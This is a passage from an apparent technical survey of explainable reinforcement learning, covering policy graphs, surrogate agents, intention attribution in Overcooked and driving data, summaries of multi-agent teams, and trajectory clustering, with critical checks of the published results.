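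Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, from the same group, later reported in *xSRL* (2025) that CAPS alone did not give people enough insight into why an agent chose a particular action. Their version adds estimates of future reward and of the risk of breaking a safety rule to each node, and marks whether the task or safety motivated each action. People understood the agents about as accurately with plain CAPS graphs as with the new ones. Shefin and colleagues think the main advantage of their version is that it helps developers find and repair unsafe behavior.

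## Testing a graph by letting it act, and reading intentions from it (2021 to 2026)

The CAPS user studies measured whether people could read a policy graph, but not whether the graph was accurate. Since 2021, a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya has tested its graphs by replacing the original agent with a surrogate that chooses its actions using only the graph. More recently, the group has used the same graphs to estimate what an agent is about to do and for what purpose.

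### Building the graph by counting

The group describes states with hand-written predicates, as Hayes and Shah did, and estimates the graph's probabilities by counting. It keeps the agent's choices, P(a | s), separate from their results, P(s′ | s, a).

Counting needs only recordings, so the method also works for a person, or for an agent whose network, rewards and training are unknown. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) presents an open Python library that builds a graph from a simulated environment or a file of recorded runs. The library, pgeon, also draws the graph, creates the surrogate agent and answers questions in the style of Hayes and Shah.

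### Letting the graph balance a pole

The surrogate test first appeared in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* by Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021). They trained 105 DQN agents on Cartpole for 10,000 to 70,000 steps each and built a graph of each agent from 2,000 runs. A run succeeds if the pole stays up for 200 steps.

The first surrogates often dropped the pole. Climent and colleagues suspected that the original agents had learned to hold the pole at a steady tilt while the cart moved, which none of the ten predicates could express. After they added two predicates for a pole "stuck" to the left or right, the surrogates worked. People judging the explanations might never have noticed that these predicates were missing. As printed, the new predicates are true only if the pole's angular velocity is exactly zero, which almost never happens with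 a continuous measurement. The program presumably rounds the velocity.

| How each action was chosen | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| by the original agent | 78.65% |
| by the graph | 78.16% |
| by the original agent or the graph, at random | 72.95% |
| by the original agent, or a random action | 5.54% |
| at random | 0% |

The first two rows have nearly equal scores, but the surrogates and originals performed differently at particular training lengths. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the surrogates succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the originals never reached 80% at any training length. The surrogates of agents trained for longer must therefore have done worse than the originals. The mixture in the third row did slightly worse than either policy alone, so the two policies may sometimes have interfered with each other.

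Individual runs also differed. When the original and the surrogate started from the same conditions, the correlation was only 0.26 between their average cart movements and 0.55 between their pole movements. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph captures the agent's general strategy but may not explain every run precisely.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. An agent puts three onions in a pot, waits, collects the soup with a dish and takes it to a service counter. The researchers trained a pair of agents for each of five kitchen layouts.

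The ten predicates record what the agent and its partner are holding, the state of the pot, the next move toward each kind of object, and the partner's compass direction. These allow 37,324,800 combinations, but the graphs, each built from 1,500 games, had only 202 to 8,566 nodes.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues compared two surrogates. The greedy one always takes the most common action in its node, and the stochastic one picks each action as often as the original agent did there. The greedy surrogates consistently scored higher than the original agents in two layouts but failed in a layout with narrow corridors, where the stochastic surrogates nearly matched the originals. They therefore recommend stochastic graphs for explanation.

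The shuttle robot's five-cell graph shows how a greedy surrogate can fail. If the surrogate breaks the ties between left and right by going right, it collects a parcel and then steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever. The stochastic surrogate wanders but still makes deliveries.

As with the LunarLander models, a higher score does not make a graph a better summary. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that if a surrogate outperforms the original agent, its graph may represent a different policy. Here, the greedy surrogates may have removed random mistakes from the originals' play.

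### When the partner matters

In most layouts, the surrogates needed no information about the partner to play well. The exception was random0, a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks. One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the service counter, so they must pass things across. Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that surrogates needed the partner's direction to do well there.

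The 2024 paper by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues gives the clearest numbers. In random0, an agent and the imitation of human players it was trained to work with scored an average of 107.99 points together.

| What the graph includes about the partner | Surrogate's score minus original's |
|---|---|
| nothing | −107.99 |
| the object it is holding | −107.99 |
| its direction | +0.61 |
| both | +8.61 |

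Without the partner's direction, the surrogate scored nothing. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order. But then the surrogate would have scored exactly twice as much as the original in both of the first two rows, so the formula and the table probably have opposite signs.)

The evidence for agents trained together is less consistent. For that pair in random0, the same paper reports a loss of at most 5% no matter which partner predicates the graph includes. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that direction was necessary.

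### States the graph has never seen

When a surrogate reaches a combination of predicates that is missing from the graph, it looks for a known state that differs in only one predicate and acts as the original agent did there. If there is none, it chooses an action at random.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues tested 40 surrogates, and 39 of them spent less than 5% of their steps in new states. The exception was a greedy surrogate in random0 that lacked the partner's direction. It spent 30.6% of its steps in just 37 new states, so it probably got stuck.

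The rule treats all predicates as equally important. Whether a cook is holding soup or nothing counts the same as whether the cook's partner is to the north or the northeast. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that a distance based on the predicates' meaning could work better.

The same substitution affects explanations. In one example, someone asks why a cook holding a dish did not move up. That state is not in the graph, so the program uses a similar state in which the dishes are somewhere else, and lists the predicates that differ between that state and one where the cook does move up. Domènech i Vila and colleagues concede that this list is arguably not an explanation in itself. A reader should at least be told when the answer is about a substitute state.

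### What the surrogate test can and cannot detect

Letting the graph act can reveal errors that an average over all states would hide. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an agent at a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it goes in any direction except up.

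One graph merges yellow with green, and another merges yellow with red. The agent's actions look more predictable in the first graph, where their average entropy is about 0.95 bits, compared with 1.15 bits in the second. (The paper gives 0.71 and 0.89, which rank the graphs the same way.) But a greedy surrogate using the first graph would always go left on green and never earn a reward, while one using the second would earn every reward.

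A surrogate uses only P(a | s), and the real environment determines what happens next, so the test does not check the graph's transition probabilities. The shuttle robot's two-node graph would pass perfectly despite its wrong trip lengths. A good surrogate score is therefore evidence about the actions in each node, but not about forecasts that chain several edges, which the group's method for reading intentions relies on.

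### From desires to intentions

People often explain behavior by its purpose. A cook who puts a pot on the stove might say they are making pasta, not that the stove was free. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) adds such explanations to policy graphs.

The person asking first suggests a desire, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d to take there. The desire to serve soup, for example, covers all states in which the agent holds soup and faces the service counter, and its action is "interact". The agent's intention I_d(s) is the probability that, starting from s, it will at some point carry out the desire. Outside S_d, this is the average intention over the possible next states:

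I_d(s) = Σ P(a, s′ | s) · I_d(s′)

Inside S_d, the agent may act on the desire at once or do something else first:

I_d(s) = P(a_d | s) + Σ_{a≠a_d} P(a, s′ | s) · I_d(s′)

The algorithm computes these values backward from the desire:

1. Give every state an intention of zero.
2. In each state of S_d, add the probability that the agent takes the action a_d.
3. Pass each addition back to the states that can come just before, multiplied by the probability of moving on from there. Leave out moves that already fulfill the desire, so that the result is a probability and not an expected number of fulfillments.
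4. Keep going back, but drop any contribution smaller than a cutoff, usually 0.0001.

An agent that repeatedly serves soup will almost certainly serve it eventually from nearly any state, so by the definition its intention to serve soup should almost always be close to 1. The published values are often much lower, presumably because the cutoff removes long paths.

Suppose an agent has three equally likely next states at every step, and every path leads to the desire. When the agent is eight steps away, each path has a probability of 3⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00015, and together the paths give the correct intention of 1. When it is nine steps away, each path has a probability of about 0.00005, so the algorithm drops them all and the intention is 0. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do mean intentions to be desires that the agent will accomplish soon, but an explicit limit on the number of steps would express this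 more clearly.

### The commitment threshold

A low intention can mislead a reader who overestimates small probabilities. The method therefore attributes an intention to the agent only where I_d(s) is at least a commitment threshold C, which the reader chooses. Two measures show the effect of that choice:

- The attributed intention probability is the share of time the agent spends in states with an attributed intention. It measures how much of the behavior the method can explain.
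- The expected intention is the average of I_d(s) over those states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. It estimates how often an attributed intention is fulfilled.

Lowering C explains more of the behavior, but less reliably. The expected intention cannot be below C, because it averages only states whose intention is at least C. An expected intention of 90% is a forecast computed from the graph's own probabilities, not a measure of how often the agent went on to fulfill the intention in new runs.

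### Will the cook serve the soup?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues demonstrate the method on the agent trained to work with a partner that imitates human players, in a small kitchen with one pot. In state 11, the agent holds a dish and faces a pot of finished soup, with its partner to the southwest. With C set to 0.5, they use the method to answer three questions.

*What does the agent intend to do?* It intends to serve soup, with an intention of 0.505.

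*Why would it interact with the pot?* Because this raises the intention to serve by 0.08 on average.

*How would it serve the soup?* The method follows the most favorable next state at each step:

| Action | Intention to serve afterward |
|---|---|
| interact (fill the dish) | 0.82 |
| move right | 0.89 |
| move down | 1.0 |
| interact (serve the soup) | fulfilled |

This plan is optimistic. An average increase of 0.08 brings the intention to only about 0.585, well below the 0.82 in the table, so interacting often turns out worse than the plan assumes. A second algorithm samples random continuations and reports them all, including those in which the intention falls below the threshold.

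The intention is only 0.505 because of the partner, which is near the dishes and often picks one up, but then can't collect the soup and stops cooking. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the agent has adapted by giving up on serving 49.5% of the time and leaving it to the partner. This is a useful finding about how the two work together, but a reader who set C at 0.51 would get no explanation for this state.

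### What the graphs showed about the pairs

In the same small kitchen, both trained pairs divided the work, with one agent mostly cooking and the other mostly serving. The division was complete in the pair trained together, while the human-like agent in the other pair occasionally served. Intentions were attributed to the serving agents only about 15% of the time.

In random0, only one cook in each pair could reach the pots. In the pair trained together, this cook had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with an expected intention of 91%. In the other pair, it spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, because its partner often delayed it. The cooks on the other side of the counter, who could not reach the pots or the service counter, had no attributed intentions. They may still have acted with purpose, because the list of desires did not include passing an onion across.

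In another layout, the score alone would have been misleading. The pair with the human-like agent averaged 102 points, but the human-like agent had done all the work. The graph showed that its partner was never in a position to fulfill any of the listed desires.

An agent that acted at random had a high expected intention in the small kitchen, but only in states where it spent less than 0.1% of its time. Expected intention is therefore not very informative without the share of time it applies to.

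A plot of intentions over time can also help a person find problems. In one game in random0, the agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps, while both pots were full and the partner kept passing onions instead of a dish. Later, the agent stood beside the service counter holding soup but failed to serve it. An onion lay on the counter in front of the agent, a situation missing from the graph, and the agent alternated between turning and trying to interact with the onion.

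### Explaining recorded driving

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, each about 20 seconds long with 40 frames. Human drivers controlled the recorded cars, so despite the title, the results describe human driving.

Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering and lane position, and nearby signs, crosswalks and road users. They allow 122,880 combinations, almost four times the number of frames (roughly 33,000), although many combinations never occur. The researchers listed safe desires, such as keeping to the lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

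| Desire (C = 0.5) | Share of time attributed | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| any | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| stop or brake for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Lane keeping, the only common desire, accounts for most of the first row. It is also easy to fulfill, since a car following its lane only has to go straight, accelerate or brake.

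The stop sign result, which looks alarming, depends on how the researchers defined the desire. A car "ignores" a sign if it is moving near one and neither brakes nor stops in a single half-second frame. A driver who rolls toward the sign for half a second and then makes a proper stop fulfills both "ignore" and "approach". Checking whether the car had stopped before it passed the sign would be a better test.

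At night, the car showed neither stop sign desire in the graph. Montese and colleagues suggest that its vision may be limited, that the labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. Near a sign the car either brakes or it doesn't, so in any such state at least one of the two actions has a probability of 0.5 or more, which is enough to attribute an intention. Since neither was attributed, the night data must contain practically no frames of a car moving near a labeled stop sign, and the result reflects this gap rather than how people drive at night.

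In one scene, the car began to change lanes earlier than its intentions suggested. The researchers traced the mismatch to another problem with the data, a lane divider missing from the map.

The same scene shows how an incomplete list of desires can produce a poor explanation. The recorded car braked when another car cut in. The method's explanation was that braking had a 20% chance of increasing the intention to change to the left lane, by only 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a collision, but the list did not include that desire. Montese and colleagues recognize the gap and propose adding such desires.

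### Motivation or opportunity?

In a follow-up, *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) points out that the intention value combines the agent's choices with how easily the environment lets it succeed. A value of 0.5 could mean that an agent is trying its best at something difficult or making little effort at something easy.

The proposed solution is a potential intention, the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action to serve the desire. An agent with an intention of 0.5 is doing all it can if its potential intention is also 0.5, but it often chooses to do something else if its potential intention is 1.

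Merged states can distort this comparison. Suppose a door is locked half the time, and the agent can see whether it is locked but the predicates don't include this. The agent pushes the door only when it is unlocked, so every recorded push succeeds. The graph then gives a potential intention of 1 for opening the door at once but an actual intention of 0.5, so the agent appears to pass up half its chances even though it takes every one.

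Montese also plans to infer how agents prioritize intentions, such as changing lanes and staying safe, and whether one intention helps or hinders another. This continues the program in Gimenez-Abalos's *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (2024), which moves from explaining actions to explaining purposes and then deliberation. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations of this kind are possible for agents that contain large language models.

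### Attributing intentions to an agent that may have none

The method will attribute an intention to anything whose behavior makes an outcome likely, including an agent that acts at random. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that not all agents have explicit intentions and that the attribution may be formally wrong. They argue that people explain behavior this way all the time, and that the attribution should be judged by whether it is useful, reliable and easy to understand. Their method at least turns a casual guess about an agent's purpose into a quantified hypothesis.

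*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) independently uses a similar definition. It treats an intention as reaching a goal in an MDP, but more cautiously describes its definitions as evidence of intentional behavior.

The reply is convincing when the aim is to predict what an agent will do, because "it intends to serve soup" is then shorthand for a probability. It is weaker when the aim is to assign responsibility, which Montese and colleagues mention as a use. They write that the car "intentionally ignores humans" in some states, but the numbers show only that it was unlikely to slow down enough with a pedestrian ahead. The driver may not have seen the pedestrian, or may have had plenty of room. The group also hasn't tested whether explaining an agent's behavior by its purpose helps people understand it, and both 2025 papers leave user studies for later.

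### Multiplying probabilities across merged states

The other objection is that the probability of an intention several steps ahead may be wrong. It is calculated by multiplying edge probabilities, and the result is guaranteed to be correct only if the grouping is lumpable, which groupings based on a handful of predicates rarely are.

The soup example suggests how large the effect can be. The 2024 paper describes what appears to be the same situation as state 11, but without the partner predicates, and reports an intention to serve of 0.82 instead of 0.505. If it is the same situation, the coarser graph averages over the partner's possible positions and greatly overestimates the intention to serve when the partner is near the dishes.

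Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues state that they assume the graph is Markovian. Their 2024 paper also lists merged states as one possible reason an agent fails to fulfill a high intention. They recommend looking for such failures in the recorded runs and improving the predicates.

That procedure can find cases where the agent has a high intention but doesn't fulfill the desire, but it can miss smaller errors throughout the graph. A more systematic check would use new recordings. After visits to states with an intention of about 0.8, the agent should fulfill the desire about 80% of the time, within the number of steps the forecast covers. This would test the edges directly, which the surrogate agents cannot do, and would require no more access to the agent than building the graph did.

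## Summarizing teams of agents (2022 to 2026)

Each of the Overcooked graphs that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built describes one cook and represents the partner with a few predicates. But someone in charge of a team of rescue robots wants to know which robots do which tasks, in what order, and which of them work together.

A policy graph of a whole team needs a node for every combination of its agents' states. Two shuttle robots with eight states each have 64 possible combinations, and five have 32,768. A trained team usually reaches only some of them, but the graph can still be too large to read.

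Drawing a separate graph for each robot avoids this growth but hides how the robots' choices are connected. Suppose two rescue robots start their runs in these ways:

| Share of runs | Robot A's first task | Robot B's first task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | obstacle | fire |
| 30% | fire | obstacle |
| 30% | fire | victim |

Fighting the fire is the most common first task in both robots' graphs (60% of runs for robot A and 40% for robot B). Someone comparing the graphs would conclude that the robots often begin by fighting the fire together, but they never do.

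### A chart of the most probable run

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarized teams under central control, in which a single policy chooses the actions of all the agents. Their method builds a joint policy graph and then reduces it to one run:

1. Build the graph by counting, with one node for every recorded combination of the robots' predicates.
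2. Find the most probable path from the start to a state where the team has finished all its tasks. Giving each edge of probability P the length −log P turns this into a shortest-path problem.
3. Keep only the steps at which a robot completes a task, and draw them as a chart with one row per robot.

In their example, a drone and two ground vehicles must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Six predicates per robot allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, but the team reached only 63 of them in the recorded runs, with 577 transitions between them. The most probable path passes through eight states, which the chart reduces to three steps: the drone and one ground vehicle rescue the victim, both ground vehicles remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire.

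The chart doesn't show how common this run is. For a team of five rescue robots, the path had 24 states. If each of its 23 moves had a probability of 0.8, the whole path would have a probability of only 0.6%. The most probable path also may not give the most probable chart. If one path with a probability of 10% leads to one chart, and 20 paths with a probability of 4.5% each all lead to another, the method picks the first chart even though the second describes 90% of runs.

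The published definition is also unclear about whether an edge's probability includes how often the team chooses the action. If it covers only what happens after the action, a move the team made once in 100 visits could look certain, and the path might include it.

In a user study, 116 people answered questions about rescue teams using either these charts or animations of the same most probable run. They averaged 1.8 of 2 questions right with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. Of seven ratings, including satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the charts. Because both formats showed the same run, the study tested presentation, not the choice of run. One sample question asked which robots were required to remove an obstacle. A single run can show which robots removed it, but not whether others could have done so.

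Boggess and colleagues also adapted Hayes and Shah's question-answering method to teams. The original method failed to answer "when" questions within an hour for four or more rescue robots. They made it faster by considering only the robots and predicates relevant to the question, and people's scores rose from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6. The user supplies the rules that determine relevance, such as which robots a rescue requires. Filtering by these rules can hide a learned habit that they don't require, such as rescuing the victim only after the fire is out.

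### Checking a plan against the joint graph

The same joint graph can show whether a team would follow a plan a person proposes, such as removing the obstacle before fighting the fire. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, search the graph for a path that completes the tasks in the proposed order. If the graph has no such path, the recording may have missed one, so their program runs the policy again from the states where the team had followed the plan furthest. If it still finds no path, the program lists the reasons the plan fails, for example that robot I needs robot III's help with the rescue.

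A plan found in the graph isn't guaranteed to be feasible when the graph merges states, although they state that it must be. A path can join the start of one run to the end of another if both pass through the same node. The nodes record which tasks each robot has completed but not where the robots are, so the team may be unable to carry out the combined run.

In a study with 88 people, participants answered on average 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with these explanations, compared with 0.6 with those from an adapted single-agent method. The older method explained only the first problem with a plan, but some questions required knowing about a later problem.

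### Hasse diagrams for decentralized teams

In a decentralized team, each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. If the robots don't share a clock, their records show the order of each robot's own tasks, but not whether one robot finished before another. Boggess warns in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that combining such records carelessly can give an incomplete account of the team's behavior or include behavior that does not exist.

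*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) combines the records in a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order, in which only some pairs of tasks have a fixed order. Each node is a task, labeled with the robots that completed it, and arrows lead from earlier tasks to later ones. The diagram omits arrows implied by others, so if task A comes before B and B before C, there is no arrow from A to C.

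Suppose robot A removes an obstacle and then helps rescue a victim, while robot B fights a fire and then helps with the same rescue. The algorithm starts with an empty node and reads one robot's record at a time:

| Record | Task | Change to the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | obstacle | new node "obstacle (A)", with an arrow from the start |
| A, second | victim | new node "victim (A)", with an arrow from "obstacle" |
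| B, first | fire | new node "fire (B)", with an arrow from the start |
| B, second | victim | the existing node becomes "victim (A, B)", with an arrow from "fire" |

The last step is to remove redundant arrows, but here there are none. The finished diagram shows that the obstacle and the fire both came before the rescue, in an unknown order, and that the robots did the rescue together.

If robot B had instead helped with the rescue first and then fought the fire, the algorithm would have drawn an arrow from the start to "victim" and then removed it, because the path through "obstacle" already gives the order. The result would be a straight line from obstacle to victim to fire. This order correctly puts the obstacle before the fire, even though neither robot did both of those tasks, because the joint rescue links the two robots' records.

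The researchers prove that every diagram built this way is correct and complete. Correctness means that for any path through the diagram and any robot, the tasks on the path that the robot worked on, if any, are in the same order as in the robot's record. Completeness means that for every robot, some path contains its whole sequence of tasks. In the first example, the path through "obstacle" contains all of A's tasks and the path through "fire" contains all of B's.

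The theorem applies to a single run, so a "complete" diagram may omit most of what the policy does. An arrow shows only that one task came before another in that run, so a person who reads it as a requirement could be wrong. For example, Robot A may have been able to rescue the victim without removing the obstacle.

The algorithm also assumes that each task happens only once. The shuttle robot's repeated pickups and deliveries would produce a cycle, which a partial order cannot contain. Numbering the deliveries would remove the cycle, but the diagram would grow with the length of the run, whereas a policy graph can show the routine as a loop.

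### Why the diagrams are so small

Boggess and colleagues compared the diagrams with separate graphs for each robot, which they adapted from CAPS. The table shows the largest version of each task.

| Task | Robots | Tasks to complete | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in separate graphs | Edges in separate graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 525 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 714 |
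| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 258 |

Much of the Hasse diagrams' compactness comes from the fact that each covers only one run, while the separate graphs pool 100. The 100 search-and-rescue runs produced 100 different diagrams, and drawing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the separate graphs.

The number of nodes also doesn't depend on how complicated the team's behavior is. Each diagram has one node for the start and one for each completed task, which gives the numbers in the table.

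The separate graphs, however, are larger than necessary. In every row, the number of nodes minus the number of edges equals the number of robots. If each robot's graph is connected, it must therefore be a tree, whose branches split wherever two runs differ and never rejoin, even if the runs continue identically. A graph that merged all moments with the same last completed task would need at most 20 nodes per robot in the warehouse, or 80 in total. It would lose the order of earlier tasks but still combine all 100 runs.

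The 100 search-and-rescue diagrams have only six different edge counts, which the researchers treat as evidence of a regular structure. But diagrams with the same edge count can describe opposite behavior. For example, "obstacle, then fire, then victim" has as many edges as "victim, then fire, then obstacle".

They suggest simulating many runs and showing the most frequent diagram. But when all 100 diagrams are different, the one shown represents only a single run. A better summary of all the runs might list, for each pair of tasks, the share of runs in which one came first, the other came first, or the order was unknown. Seven tasks form only 21 pairs, so the list would stay short no matter how many runs there were. A second table could show how often each group of robots did each task.

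The warehouse example has the largest difference in size, but its diagrams show little about cooperation. They average 19 edges, the fewest that can connect 20 nodes, so no task has arrows arriving from two others, unlike the joint rescue in the example with robots A and B. The diagrams are probably little more than separate task lists that share a starting node.

### What people learned from the summaries

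Twenty people used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older, separate graphs. Their ratings of the two differed little, except that they rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the familiar flowchart style of the older graphs.

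The participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of ordering rules in words, both derived from Hasse diagrams that they did not see. The study therefore supports presenting joint plans in this form, but doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams.

The new summaries covered the three most frequent plans from 100 runs and gave the share of runs for each. People can see from them which robots act together, which the separate graphs do not show. But three plans cannot establish that one task always comes before another, because the remaining runs may include exceptions.

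The diagrams can also be used to answer questions about when robots do a task. If a diagram doesn't fix the order of two tasks, the answer lists the other task as one that "may" be needed first. In a second study, 21 people predicted behavior significantly better with these answers than with those from an older method, which listed only definite conditions. Some of the study's questions were about which tasks could happen next, and the older method couldn't mention uncertain ones.

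Including possible conditions as well as certain ones can make the answers long. For the warehouse, the method found no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, far too many for a person to use.

### Pooling a team's runs into a timetable

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what agents do together over time from 1,000 recorded runs of each of four team tasks, rather than diagramming a single run. The method groups similar events, divides a run into about ten intervals, and averages the actions in each. It keeps only actions that at least two agents share and merges consecutive intervals with the same pattern.

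For four tanks in a scenario based on the video game StarCraft II, the summary is a short timetable: retreat and spread out, advance, then attack the enemies together in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. When the researchers tested the timetable as they would a surrogate agent, by having the tanks follow it, the tanks won 93.2% of games, compared with 93.7% for the original policy. Without the instruction to spread out, they won only 19.8%, so the timetable included an important part of the strategy.

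This scenario involves little randomness, and the timetable depends only on the time, not on what the tanks see. As with the pruned Atari agents, the timetable's success doesn't show that the original agents ignored their surroundings. In two of the other tasks, objects start in random places. If a team goes left in half of the runs and right in the other half, averaging by time would mix the two strategies. Wai and colleagues don't report win rates for timetables in those two tasks.

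## Clustering whole trajectories to find strategies and rare behavior (2022 to 2026)

Averaging a team's actions by time mixes its strategies when different runs follow different plans. A state graph does the same whenever two strategies pass through one node. Suppose that in half its runs, a delivery robot takes the north corridor, crosses a hall and unloads at dock 1. In the other half, it takes the south corridor, crosses the same hall and unloads at dock 2. The graph has one node for the hall, and each edge out of it has a probability of 50%. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives four routes at 25% each, two of which the robot has never taken.

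Clustering whole runs avoids this error because it assigns each run to a single group. The two routines would form two clusters, each with its own unbranched graph. Deciding when two runs are alike is now the hard part, since runs differ in length and rarely match step by step, even when the agent follows the same plan.

One solution is dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis of two runs to align them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Most methods instead turn each run into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can handle.

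### Joint strategies and individual ones

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, learn such embeddings for groups of agents. Their model, MOHBA, needs only recorded states and actions. It gives each run one code for the group's joint behavior and one code for each agent, and it learns the codes by maximizing

Σ log πⁱ(aₜⁱ | sₜ, zⁱ) − β · (D_agents + D_joint)

The first term is high when agent i's code zⁱ makes the agent's recorded actions easy to predict. D_agents measures how far the agents' codes differ from what the joint code predicts. D_joint measures how far the joint code differs from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The constant β weights the two penalties.

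In one test, three agents earned rewards for climbing any of three hills. Two of the 50 training runs ended with similar total rewards, but the agents had settled on different hills. The joint codes of these two runs were far apart, and the individual codes showed that one agent behaved the same way in both.

In another game, two agents earned a reward if both stood in region A, or if one stood in A and the other in B. Each agent had learned to go to either region, which allows four combinations, but the joint codes formed only three clusters. The missing combination, with both agents in B, earns no reward. Separate summaries of each agent would not show that it was missing, just as separate graphs of the two rescue robots did not show that they never started at the fire together.

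MOHBA predicted the agents' actions much better than a simpler model without individual codes (an error of 1.3 against 6.9 in the hill task), but its clusters were hardly tighter (0.17 against 0.18). The two levels are therefore mainly useful for showing which agent changed. Clumps in the joint codes are also weak evidence of distinct strategies, because the model favors codes that form clumps.

A better test used OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. OpenAI had published versions from different stages of training, with labels written by people. Omidshafiei and colleagues mixed 100 runs from each of four versions, labeled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". The clusters matched the labels well on a plot, though the researchers give no score for the match. Each label describes a version of the agents rather than a particular run, so a "ramp defense" run may contain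 no ramp defense. The result shows that the embedding can separate the versions, which is easier than finding the strategies of a single version.

### Attributing a decision to a cluster of training runs

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, cluster the runs an agent learned from, in order to find out which past experience led to a decision. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data. The method has five steps:

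1. Feed each run through a sequence model and average the outputs to get its embedding.
2. Cluster the embeddings with X-means, a version of K-means that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Summarize the whole dataset in one embedding, and do the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. Train a new agent on each reduced dataset.
5. For a given state, find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. Among these, pick the one whose dataset changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster missing from it.

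They applied this to 60 runs in a small grid world, 717 in Seaquest and 1,000 of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They cut the longer runs into pieces of 25 or 30 steps. This gave 10, 8 and 10 clusters respectively, which they describe with phrases such as "falling into the lava" and "filling in oxygen".

In the grid world, retraining without one cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states, so the comparison can single out influential runs. In Seaquest, removing any of the eight clusters changed the action in 90% to 94% of states. The game has 18 possible actions, so two agents acting at random would differ in 94% of states. Retraining therefore seems to have changed nearly all of the agent's behavior, whichever cluster was missing.

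If all differing actions count as equally far apart, the last part of step 5 determines most attributions. The Seaquest results fit this explanation. The two clusters whose removal changed the dataset least received 57% of the attributions, even though the agents trained without them had slightly higher estimated values than the original. Removing random sets of runs, each the same size as a cluster, would show how much of the change is due to the clusters.

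In their reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) examined the main claims of Deshmukh and colleagues. One claim is that training on fewer runs lowers the estimated value of the starting state, which held for six of the eight clusters in the original Seaquest results.

### Similar routes or the same policy

Different policies can produce runs that look alike, so Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group runs by the policy that produced them. Their first method, PG-Kmeans, resembles K-means with a policy in place of each center. It trains one network per cluster to imitate that cluster's runs, moves each run to the cluster whose network most likely produced its actions, and repeats. Their second method, CAAE, learns an embedding for each run while pulling it toward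 one of several learned centers.

They tested both on mixtures of runs from known policies. The scores are normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the true policies and 1 when they match exactly.

| Task | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Standard embedding, then K-means | Total reward, then K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
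| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | – |

The fourth column suggests that clusters may be unreliable when runs are embedded with a general-purpose network. HalfCheetah was an easy test, however, since total reward alone separated the two policies almost perfectly. In Extra, a grid task with special cells that one policy visits and another avoids, some policies follow nearly the same path on certain maps, and neither new method worked well.

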